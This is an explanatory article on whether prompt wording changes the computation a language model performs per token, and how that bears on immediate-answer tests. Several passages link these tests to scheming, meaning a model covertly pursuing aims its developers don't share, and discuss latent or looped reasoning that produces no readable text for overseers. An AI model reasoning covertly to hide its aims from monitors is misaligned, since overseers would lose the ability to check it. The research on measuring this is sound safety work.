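# Whether prompts change how much a language model computes per token, and what this does to tests of short reasoning

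## The forward pass and tests of short reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The network runs through all its layers once for each token. Most current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens, which helps them a great deal on hard problems. Researchers sometimes remove most or all of this reasoning by making a model answer immediately or almost immediately, then score its answers. The scores change with the wording and layout of the prompt, even when the new prompt adds no information about the problem, and it is not obvious how to interpret this.

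Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, supplies a clean case. He gave Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, 907 mostly easy competition maths problems, each after ten sample questions with answers. The instruction ended "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number", and he began the model's reply for it with "Answer:", which left only the number to produce. With each problem stated once, the model got 45.2% right. With the same problem pasted in five times under the same instruction, it got 51.2%. A paired test puts the odds of a gap like that arising by chance at less than one in a million. (When Greenblatt let the model reason for up to 12,000 tokens it solved 90.6%, so most of the problems were well within its reach.)

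The score alone doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 thought more about the problem when it appeared five times. The model answered with only a number in both conditions. The hardware did more arithmetic when the problem was repeated, because it had about five times as much problem text to process. That arithmetic may have contributed to the answer, or the repetition may have helped in a simpler way, such as by making it clearer which text mattered.

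### From prompt to next token

The model first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each one. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) with describing the stream as a linear channel, meaning that the layers' contributions sum and a later layer can remove an earlier layer's contribution only by adding its opposite.

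A layer in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has two parts: a feed-forward network that works on each position separately, and *attention*, which carries information between positions. As *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) explains, attention turns each position's vector into three others, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at others, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's value it adds. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. This fits a result in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), where filler tokens (tokens without content, such as dots or a count) raised scores when they came between the question and the answer, but had no effect when they came before the question, where they could not draw on it.

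After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick the next token. One run through all the layers to predict the next token is called a *forward pass*.

A language model uses the same layers to read a prompt and to generate output, but it processes the prompt's positions in parallel and generates output one token at a time. As *Stream2LLM* (2026) describes, the model stores the keys and values of every prompt position in the *KV cache*. Each new token then passes through the layers from the bottom up, and the model reads from the cache and adds the token's own keys and values to it. The cache holds much more data than the text it comes from. *Understanding Bottlenecks* puts its size at about 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B,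 a large open-weight model from Meta. Because the cache holds results from every layer, later positions can use intermediate results from earlier ones.

### Why a written step adds depth

In (38 + 47) × 6, the multiplication can't start until the addition has finished. Suppose, with invented layer counts, that a 60-layer model must answer immediately and that 85 is available at the last position after layer 25. Then 35 layers remain for multiplying by 6, which may be enough. If 85 is available only after layer 50, ten layers remain, and the model probably outputs a number near 510 but not 510 itself.

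The model can't return the late result to earlier layers for more processing, because information in a transformer moves only up through the layers and forward to later positions. At every position, attention at layer 20 reads keys and values that layer 20 computed from the output of the layers below. If an 85 first appears after layer 50, the first 50 layers can't use it at that position or any later one.

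If the model writes out the intermediate step, "85", that token enters the bottom of the stack as new input, and all 60 layers are available for the multiplication. The model has then run two passes in series, with the token carrying the result of the first into the second. A *chain of thought*, meaning reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its final answer, allows n + 1 passes in series if it is n tokens long, provided that the information passed from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next fits into a single token. Extra prompt text doesn't add passes in series. In (12 + 19) × (33 + 8), the two brackets don't depend on each other, so spare positions could in principle work on one bracket each, but the multiplication still can't start until both are done.

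*Serial depth* is the number of computing steps that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines it formally as the length of the longest path from input to output in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Each operation in the circuit is simple and takes at most two numbers. Operations that can run in parallel don't add to the depth. Adding n numbers, for example, takes about log₂ n steps, because the numbers can be added in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on. For oversight, the relevant depth is that of the longest stretch between two points that a person can read, which in an ordinary language model means between one token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at full prompt length,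 the paper calculates upper bounds of 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, where each logarithm is rounded up to a whole number:

$$D \approx L \, (17 + \log_2 S + 4 \log_2 d)$$

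The prompt affects the formula only through the logarithm of S. With d = 4,000, the bracketed term is 65 for a text of one token and 95 for a text of a billion, so pasting in a problem five times instead of once adds at most three. The formula describes how much serial work a pass has room for, but not how much of that room a given problem uses.

Some models, however, known as looped transformers, run the same layers several times before producing each token. Raschka, discussing press reports that OpenAI's Astra works this way, points out that the loops add computation in hidden states just as ordinary layers do. For such a model, "once through the layers" has to include the loops. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's present frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

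If the depth account is right, written reasoning should help most on problems that need many dependent steps. Kurtulush (2026) tested this on three open-weight models in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. On GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths problems, written steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.1% to 91.1%. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice benchmarks that rely on factual recall, the gain was between zero and 4.6 points. Within benchmarks, too, accuracy without written reasoning fell as problems needed more serial steps, while accuracy with it stayed roughly level.

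This is decent support, though Kurtulush concedes that the models may have seen ARC questions in training, which would make the flat result on ARC weaker evidence. The theorem that inspired the study guarantees failure only for prompts astronomically longer than any computer could hold, so it doesn't apply at realistic scale. The limit seen in practice is therefore on what trained layers compute in one pass, and nobody has proved that it can't change.

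More direct evidence comes from inside the network. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes work by Biran and colleagues on questions that chain two facts, where the first lookup yields a name that the second lookup needs. Early layers find the name and later layers use it. Many wrong answers arose because the name emerged too late for the second lookup. The researchers could correct such errors by copying the state of a later layer back into an earlier one and rerunning the computation. Writing out an intermediate step does roughly the same thing, since it returns the name to the early layers as text.

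The *logit lens* is a common tool for seeing when an intermediate result forms. Normally the unembedding runs only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it to a middle layer's state, which gives the token the model would predict if that layer were the last. For the sum above, it might show 85 at layer 30 and 510 at layer 55. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may disappear once later layers add their output, and that information the model relies on may never rank first at any layer. The plain readout can also be unreliable because middle layers may encode things in a different form from the last one, as *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) explains. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer to correct for this. Both versions need access to the model's internal states, which outsiders have only for open-weight models.

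### Three forms of the test

A short-reasoning evaluation restricts what a model may write before its answer. The strictest form is the *immediate answer*, with no written reasoning. Greenblatt enforced it by writing the beginning of the reply himself or, for models whose makers don't permit this, by ending the prompt with "Answer:". Models trained to reason need a further step, because they open a reasoning section by default. For one of these, Kimi K2.5, *Reading Between the Dots* reports inserting a reasoning section that is already closed and empty, so that the model continues straight to the answer.

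A token cap is looser than a limit of one forward pass because, as Kurtulush acknowledges, generating m output tokens takes m forward passes. Kurtulush allowed 32 tokens on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC, 64 on MATH, and 256 on a programming benchmark, since 32 is too few for a working function. The cap prevents the model from writing out reasoning of useful length, though 32 tokens could still hold a line of arithmetic if the model ignored the instruction to answer directly.

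The loosest form of the test runs a reasoning model at its lowest effort setting. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, this setting is a line of text in the system prompt, "Reasoning: low", as the blog post *What Is Reasoning* shows. The model has been trained to reason more briefly when the prompt includes that line, but the software doesn't stop it from reasoning at length. The amount of written reasoning therefore varies at low effort, and testers have to count the tokens to interpret the scores.

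Some people run these tests because they cost little. Kurtulush's entire study took under $5 of rented computing, even though half of it let the models reason for up to 2,048 tokens per question. Others run them to distinguish between models that score similarly with written reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-7B and the larger Qwen-2.5-32B scored 91.1% and 93.8% with written reasoning, but 23.1% and 39.9% under the cap.

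Safety researchers use these tests for a third purpose, to estimate how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down. Chains of thought are useful for oversight because people can read them, but they become less useful as models become able to do more reasoning without them. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt calls opaque reasoning ability a key risk factor for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't share. He uses maths problems that the model must answer immediately as a proxy for that ability. Only the strict form of the test suits this purpose, because a cap or a low setting still lets the model write out some reasoning.

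This purpose also changes what counts as a fair prompt. Someone comparing two models wants the same conditions for both, but someone estimating hidden ability wants the highest score any prompt can produce, so they have reason to add whatever helps. For this reason, a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on answering questions that chain two or three facts without written reasoning reports results for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 using prompts that include the numbers 1 to 300 after the question.

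### Executed compute, used compute and apparent thinking

"More thinking per token" can mean more executed compute, more used compute or more apparent thinking. *Executed compute* is the arithmetic that the hardware performs to produce a token, which engineers can calculate from the model's architecture and the length of the text. *Used compute* is the part of that arithmetic that contributes to the answer. It is harder to measure, because researchers must either intervene on the model's internals or infer it from the model's scores. *Apparent thinking* is the amount of reasoning that a reader sees in the output, whatever happens inside the model.

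Greenblatt's filler experiments separate these three quantities by placing a count from 1 to 300 between each competition problem and the answer. The count adds hundreds of positions for any model to process before the answer token, so executed compute goes up, while apparent thinking stays at zero because the model still writes only a number. With the filler, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, went from 20.2% to 20.8%, which is no real change, and on a separate set of generated arithmetic problems a count to 1,000 lowered its accuracy from 15.8% to 11.0%. The natural reading is that Opus 4.5 used some of the extra positions and GPT-4.1 did not, but this rests on accuracy alone. The prompts also differed in wording, since only the filler version told the model that the count was there "to give you extra space to process the problem", and that sentence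 could have had some effect of its own.

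## Whether a prompt changes the arithmetic done per token

The amount of arithmetic a standard language model does for each token depends on the model's size and on how much text comes before the token, but not on the wording of that text. The model performs the same number of multiplications and additions after "The capital of France is" as after an equally long fragment of a proof.

The usual estimate is for a *dense* model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (the numbers that training sets) for every token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so N parameters cost about 2N operations per token. Attention costs extra, because in every layer the model compares the new token's query with the key of each earlier position and then adds up the values. With vectors of length d, the comparison takes about 2d operations per earlier position and the sum takes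 another 2d. For L layers and a context of n tokens, this gives

$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2N + 4Lnd$$

For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, the first term is 16 billion operations. The attention term is about 0.5 billion after 1,000 tokens of text and 52 billion after 100,000. So the model does about four times as much arithmetic for a token at the end of the longer text. This is true even if the added text is irrelevant to the question, so more arithmetic per token doesn't imply more reasoning.

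Very little of this additional arithmetic is serial, because serial depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 adds about 133 steps, or roughly 1%, to the limit Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Gemma 3 27B. The estimate is also too high for long texts in many current models. Sheffield and colleagues note that frontier models use sparse attention, in which each position attends to only some of the earlier positions.

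The prompts in short-reasoning tests mostly differ in length by much less than 99,000 tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a ten-token request to think carefully adds about 5 million operations, or 0.03%, to the computation for the answer token. Three hundred filler tokens add 1%. Processing the filler takes far more, about 4.8 trillion operations, because each of the 300 tokens goes through all the layers. Nearly all the work that filler adds is therefore done at positions before the answer token.

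### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are *mixture-of-experts* models rather than dense ones. Such a model has many alternative feed-forward networks in a layer, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A small trained router scores the experts for the token's vector, which then goes to those with the highest scores. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a model in which each token uses four of 128 experts. Some designs add a shared expert that every token uses.

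For mixture-of-experts models, N in the estimate counts only the parameters active for one token. Mixtral-8x7B runs two of the eight experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, so about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026). It therefore needs about 26 billion operations per token, not counting attention, while a dense model of the same size would need 94 billion.

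In a mixture-of-experts model, a prompt can change which experts run. The router chooses experts using a vector that already contains information from the surrounding text, so rewording a question may send the same token to different experts. The model then computes with different weights, which could suit the problem better or worse, but the number of operations stays the same. If accuracy rose for this reason, it would rise without any extra computation per token.

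Some newer designs also let the number of active experts vary. LongCat-Flash has "zero-computation experts" that return their input unchanged (*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, 2026). The router still selects a fixed number of experts per token, but a token needs less computation when some of them are zero-computation experts. Other routers select every expert that scores above a threshold. *DynaMoE* (2026) estimates an average of about 2.4 experts per token with typical settings and eight experts in a layer, compared with the usual fixed two. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) lists several more methods, including one that assigns more experts to harder inputs.

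In a model like this, changing the prompt can change how much compute the model executes, even if the prompt's length stays the same. It's less clear that harder problems get more compute. *LD-MoLE* (2025), which uses small add-on modules as experts, claims that harder tokens need more of them, but its evidence is that rare tokens activated more experts than common ones. An easy question full of unusual names could therefore use more compute than a hard question in plain words.

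The experts in a layer also run in parallel, so using more of them hardly lengthens the chain of dependent steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic depth calculator returned 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active, and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones, but their example has only 28 layers, which may explain much of the gap.

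### Looped layers and early halting

Looped models do lengthen the chain. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a four-layer model runs layers 2 and 3 three times before moving on to layer 4, so the data pass through eight layers in all, and the model does eight layers' worth of arithmetic while storing the weights of only four.

Looping a model's layers doesn't by itself make the amount of arithmetic depend on the prompt. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs its 22 layers exactly twice for every token, whatever the prompt. Its developers found that a third pass improved the model slightly but wasn't worth the extra computation.

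In other looped designs, the prompt does change the arithmetic done per token. In Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, a trained router sets how many times each token goes through a shared group of layers. In one version, it assigns one, two or three passes at the start. The router uses the token's vector, which depends on context, so the same word can get one pass in one sentence and three in another. A research model with 3.5 billion parameters can use a simpler rule, which stops the looping on a token once two successive passes predict almost the same thing. When the operator fixed the number of loops instead, the model's score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, levelled off after about eight loops, while its maths and programming scores benefited from more.

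ByteDance's looped model Ouro shows why the software should be checked as well as the model's design. Ouro is designed to run its 48 layers up to four times per token, and a trained gate picks the pass whose output is used. But Raschka points out that the released code computes all four passes before it selects one. The hardware therefore runs 192 layers for every token, even though the number of passes that contribute to the output varies with the input.

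Lakkapragada (2026), in *CosmicFish-HRM*, measured how the number of steps varies between prompts. The model, which is tiny at 83 million parameters, has six ordinary layers, then a core that repeats for up to 16 steps, then six more layers. After each step, a trained component averages the core's state over all positions and computes one score for halting and one for continuing. The loop ends when the halting score is higher. Training includes a small penalty per step to encourage early stopping.

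The model took an average of 2.8 steps on "The capital of France is", 4.8 on an unfinished sentence about photosynthesis, 7.0 on a syllogism about roses, and 8.4 on a well-known puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. Each step of the core involves 16 runs through a layer. Including the 12 ordinary layers, the total is about 56 layer runs for the capital of France and 124 for the syllogism, so the computation was more than twice as deep for the syllogism.

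These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of difficulty. Lakkapragada chose the four prompts as illustrations, and the harder ones are also longer. Examples from a version of the model trained to follow instructions don't fit the pattern. It used 15.0 steps per token in reply to "Hello", 5.8 on 1 + 2, and 10.5 on 5 + 5, which it got wrong.

Across all benchmark tasks, the model ran a mean of 2.7 steps, with a standard deviation of 5.9. That is almost the largest spread possible for a count between 0 and 16 with that mean. It would result if about one input in six ran all 16 steps and the rest stopped at once, so the halting component seems mostly to choose between running every step and running none. Despite the extra machinery, the model scored 26.2% on HellaSwag, below the 29.7% of GPT-2 Small, a much older model of similar size.

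Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tests more cleanly whether a model can match its depth to what a problem needs, because the required depth is known. One task asks whether a path connects two points in a network, and in each step the model can pass information along only one link. A question about points eight links apart therefore needs about eight steps. When Chen set the number of steps, accuracy stayed at chance until the steps matched the distance, then rose abruptly to near-perfect. A comparison model that learned when to halt barely increased its step count as distances grew beyond those in training, and its accuracy was at chance from eight links onward.

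These are small models on artificial tasks, and the core of Chen's has under a million parameters, so larger models may well learn to halt more sensibly. For now, a higher step count is weak evidence that a model has detected a harder problem. CosmicFish-HRM also bases its halting decision on an average over the whole text, so words unrelated to the problem could change the step count.

### Commercial models

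Outsiders mostly can't tell whether the leading commercial models do any of this. In September 2026, press coverage of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew wide attention to looping. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked a new technique to better performance and less visible thinking. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"* (Kahn, 2026) covered the reaction. Astral Codex Ten treats the looping as established. Raschka thinks it highly likely, but stresses that the evidence is unverified reporting and that the chief scientist's remark about depth would also fit a model with more ordinary layers.

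Even if Astra loops, its prompts may not affect how many times it does so. A fixed number of loops, as in Nanbeige4.2-3B, would raise the arithmetic for all prompts alike. Two equally long prompts would need different amounts of arithmetic only if the loop count depended on the input, and nobody outside OpenAI has the weights needed to check whether it does.

A prompt can also change the compute per token by changing which model answers. A chat product could send easy-looking questions to a small model and hard-looking ones to a large model, so a phrase such as "this is difficult" might change the amount of arithmetic. The difference could be large and could go in either direction. Raschka cites figures in which GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, so the model that does less arithmetic per token may not do less per answer. A tester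 can rule out such routing only by calling a specific model and confirming that the provider doesn't substitute another.

### Limits on serial work between written tokens

For models without adaptive loops, the architecture limits serial depth, and better wording can't raise that limit. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) treats depth as a function of the architecture, and Sheffield and colleagues define their version so that a developer can calculate it before training begins. Neither prompting nor ordinary training after the first stage changes it. Among open-weight models that reason in text, they find none deeper than 17,000 steps, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that depth.

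Designs that pass hidden states forward instead of text can go far beyond this. In Coconut, for instance, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token. A hundred such steps have a hundred times the depth of one pass and produce no text for a person to read along the way.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, prove that a model can also need fewer hidden steps than written ones. They represent a problem as a graph of operations. Written reasoning does one operation at a time, so the number of steps grows with the number of operations. A looped model can do all the operations on one level at once, so it needs only about as many loops as the graph has levels. For example, (12 + 19) × (33 + 8) has three operations on two levels, so in this idealised picture it takes three written steps or two loops. The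 proof allows the model to grow with the problem, so it doesn't show what a model of fixed size can do. Xu and Sato also prove that written reasoning can estimate some quantities that a deterministic loop can't, because the model picks tokens at random from its predictions and can use those samples to make the estimate.

Recurrent layers are a different kind of exception because they make serial depth depend on prompt length. Each layer carries a state that it updates at every token, so the longest chain of dependent steps can run through every token of the prompt as well as up through the layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that depth then grows in proportion to the number of layers plus the number of tokens. Some recurrent designs have updates simple enough to combine in parallel, which slows this growth. Sheffield and colleagues count significantly more depth per layer in Kimi-K3,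 an open-weight model with layers called Gated DeltaNets, than in standard transformers, though its total depth is still under 17,000. In a model with fully sequential recurrent layers, filler tokens could add serial steps before the answer, which they can't do in a standard transformer.

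## How deep into the network a prediction keeps changing

A standard transformer runs all its layers for every token, so we can't tell from the amount of compute whether the later layers contribute anything. Given (38 + 47) × 6, a 60-layer model might already predict 510 at layer 40 and hardly change that prediction afterwards, or it might still favour 500 at layer 57. If a prompt led the model to use more of its layers, one sign would be that its prediction keeps changing until later in the network.

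Researchers have two main measures of how deep into the network a prediction keeps changing. *Effective depth* is the layer after which a model mostly refines a prediction instead of building new features. The *deep-thinking ratio* (DTR) is the share of generated tokens whose prediction settles only in the last layers.

### Effective depth

The idea of effective depth comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*. They compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the stream as it enters the layer. If the layer adds u to a stream h, the cosine similarity of the two is

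$$\cos(u, h) = \frac{u \cdot h}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A value near zero suggests that the layer is adding a new feature, a negative value that it is erasing something, and a positive value that it is strengthening what is already there.

The measure can miss new features, as Csordás and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the stream is (2, 0). A layer that adds (0, 1) writes a new feature and has a similarity of 0. A layer that adds (1, 1) writes the same new feature but also strengthens the old one, so its similarity is 0.71 and it looks like a layer that mostly strengthens existing features. Models also probably store more features than their vectors have dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles.

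In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten GSM8K problems, the similarity was mostly negative through much of the first half of the network and turned sharply positive around the middle. From about the same point, each layer except the last few added much less relative to the size of the stream. The model's prediction, as read by the logit lens, also started to approach its final form there. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half builds features and the second half mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

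The second half of the network still matters for the current prediction. When the researchers skipped one of its layers, the layers above hardly changed what they added, but the prediction suffered about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. When they skipped layers only at earlier positions, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. Later positions therefore reuse little of what the second half computes.

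If models solved longer problems by stacking more steps in one pass, harder questions should make more use of later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens:

$$d = \sum_{l} l \, \frac{e_l}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here e_l is the influence of layer l. The score stayed roughly the same across the difficulty levels of the MATH dataset, and across the number of facts that had to be chained together to answer a question in the MQuAKE dataset. With only 20 questions per level, the test could have missed a small trend.

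Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, quantified these observations for twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family using three criteria. For the first, they averaged the cosine similarities of each layer's attention part, its feed-forward part and the two combined, and took the layer where the average turns from negative to positive.

The other two criteria use the logit lens. One uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. It defines effective depth as the layer where the divergence between a layer's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. The other compares the five most likely tokens at each layer with the final five, and defines effective depth as the first layer where the overlap exceeds 0.3. For a single token, at least two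 of the five must match.

They applied all three to HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24, a hard maths competition for high-school students. These are some of the results, given as layer numbers:

| Model | Layers | Criterion | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | Cosine | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | KL | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | Top-five overlap | 61 | 60 | 60 |
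| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | Cosine | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | Cosine | 16 | 11 | 16 |
| Qwen-1.5B, R1-distilled | 28 | KL | 20 | 1 | 24 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more layers for harder problems. By the cosine criterion, though, seven of the twelve models have a greater effective depth on AIME24 than on HellaSwag, by one to four layers, and none has a smaller one. The kind of text may explain this difference, since HellaSwag consists of everyday prose and AIME24 of maths. GSM8K and AIME24 are both maths but differ greatly in difficulty, and from GSM8K to AIME24 the cosine depth rises in three models, falls in four and stays the same in five. By the overlap criterion, effective depth rises from HellaSwag to AIME24 in only one model and falls in four.

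Some of the values can't be right. It isn't credible that a small reasoning model's predictions nearly settle after layer 1 on school maths but take 20 layers on HellaSwag. The divergence probably dipped below the halfway mark near the bottom of the network and rose again. The drop from 16 to 11 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also hard to explain, because no other model shows anything like it. Hu and colleagues describe their metrics as fairly simple and somewhat unstable, especially the logit-lens ones. So the study is good evidence against a large increase in depth, but it couldn't reliably detect an increase of two or three layers.

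It also compares models before and after training on long chains of thought. The R1-distilled models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning written by its larger model R1. On AIME24, the cosine depth is 46 for both the base and distilled models with 32 billion parameters, and 30 for both with 14 billion. The distilled models reason much better, so the improvement seems to come from writing more tokens rather than using more layers for each.

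*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) applied the same criteria to models working as agents, which call tools and read the results over several turns. Qwen3's cosine depth was again steady, at 40% to 42% of the network in research, programming and table tasks, and the depths for its reasoning and ordinary versions were within a layer of each other. By contrast, GLM-4.5-Air's cosine depth was 28% on research tasks and 74% on the other two, so the steadiness may be partly a feature of Qwen models.

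Cui and Luo also claim that agents use more and deeper layers as a task goes on. Skipping a layer substantially changed few later layers in the first turn but many by the fourth. However, they recorded the largest change at any position in the text, and the text gets longer every turn. A maximum over more positions tends to be higher even if the model processes each position the same way. To separate depth from length, they would need to compare texts of equal length.

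### Questions with a known number of steps

The datasets in Hu and colleagues' study differ in much more than difficulty. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories that state one family relation per sentence, such as "Ann has a son called Tom". Each story ends with an unfinished sentence that the model has to complete with the relation between two of the people. The difficulty is set by the number of relations in the chain, from two to ten. Every answer is a single token, so this is effectively an immediate-answer test.

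In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the answer starting to emerge at the same layer regardless of chain length. In some larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it emerged several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In experiments that copied internal states between versions of a story, models also generally used more layers to combine information from different positions when the chain was longer.

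Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models adapt their depth, which seems right, because longer chains also mean longer prompts and the models did badly on many of them. At some middle layers, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first for up to half of the ten-step stories. At the last layer it did so for only 10%, and it often ranked a blank first instead. The researchers suspect this happened partly because they didn't use the chat format the model was trained on.

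After the researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, the models more clearly reached the answers to longer chains later in the network. But they also lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. Models trained with a lighter method, which adjusts only the attention weights, kept their language ability, but the logit lens no longer showed a difference between short and long chains. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps. Transformers can evidently learn to use more depth for harder problems, but ordinary training on general text seems to teach them little of this.

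Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed the effect because they averaged over many answer tokens. This is plausible because a hard problem solved in writing can consist of many easy steps. The average depth per token could therefore stay flat even in a model that uses more layers when it has to answer a hard question at once. The family stories are more relevant to short-reasoning tests, but they show only that a different question can change the depth. The researchers didn't reword a question while keeping its content the same.

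### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measure depth separately for each token the model writes. They apply the logit lens after every layer, which gives a distribution p_{t,l} over possible next tokens at step t and layer l. They then compare it with the distribution at the last layer, L, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L} + p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(p_{t,L}) - \tfrac{1}{2} H(p_{t,l})$$

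H is the entropy of a distribution, which measures how uncertain it is. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. The *settling depth* c_t is the first layer at which the lowest divergence so far is no greater than a threshold g:

$$c_t = \min\{\, l : \min_{j \le l} D_{t,j} \le g \,\}$$

A token counts as deep-thinking if it settles in the last part of the network, which starts at a fraction ρ of the layers. For an answer of T tokens, the ratio is

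$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\, c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil \,\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues set g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85, so in GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, a token counts as deep-thinking if it settles at layer 31 or later.

In a model with ten layers, 0.85 × 10 rounds up to 9, so only layers 9 and 10 count as deep. The table shows invented divergences for three tokens:

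| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| "510" | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0 |
| "so" | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0 |

"The" settles at layer 3 and "510" at layer 9, so only "510" of the two is deep-thinking. The token "So" falls below 0.5 at layer 4, rises above it, and falls below it again at layer 9. The formula uses the first drop, so "So" settles at layer 4 and is not deep-thinking. If the answer consisted of these three tokens, its DTR would be one third.

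Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, use a stricter rule that requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in all later layers. "So" would then settle at layer 9, and the DTR would be two thirds. Before applying the logit lens, they also rescale each middle-layer state the way the model rescales its last one. Chen and colleagues' formula doesn't include this step. Two studies can therefore report different ratios for the same text and model.

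A threshold of 0.5 is quite lenient. If the last layer gives 80% to "510" and 20% to "500", and a middle layer gives the reverse, the divergence is only 0.28. The token then already counts as settled at the middle layer, although the model would give a different answer there. With a 90/10 split, the divergence is 0.53, just above the threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested whether answers with a higher DTR are more often right. They used GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, a Llama model distilled from R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, on three sets of competition maths problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times with the same neutral instruction to reason step by step. The researchers sorted the answers by DTR, divided them into five equal groups and correlated the groups' DTR with their accuracy.

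The correlation between DTR and accuracy averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and was negative in only two, both on AIME 2024. The best of the measures based on the model's confidence did slightly worse, averaging 0.605. For answer length the average was −0.594, so longer answers were usually less accurate, though for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort they were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks.

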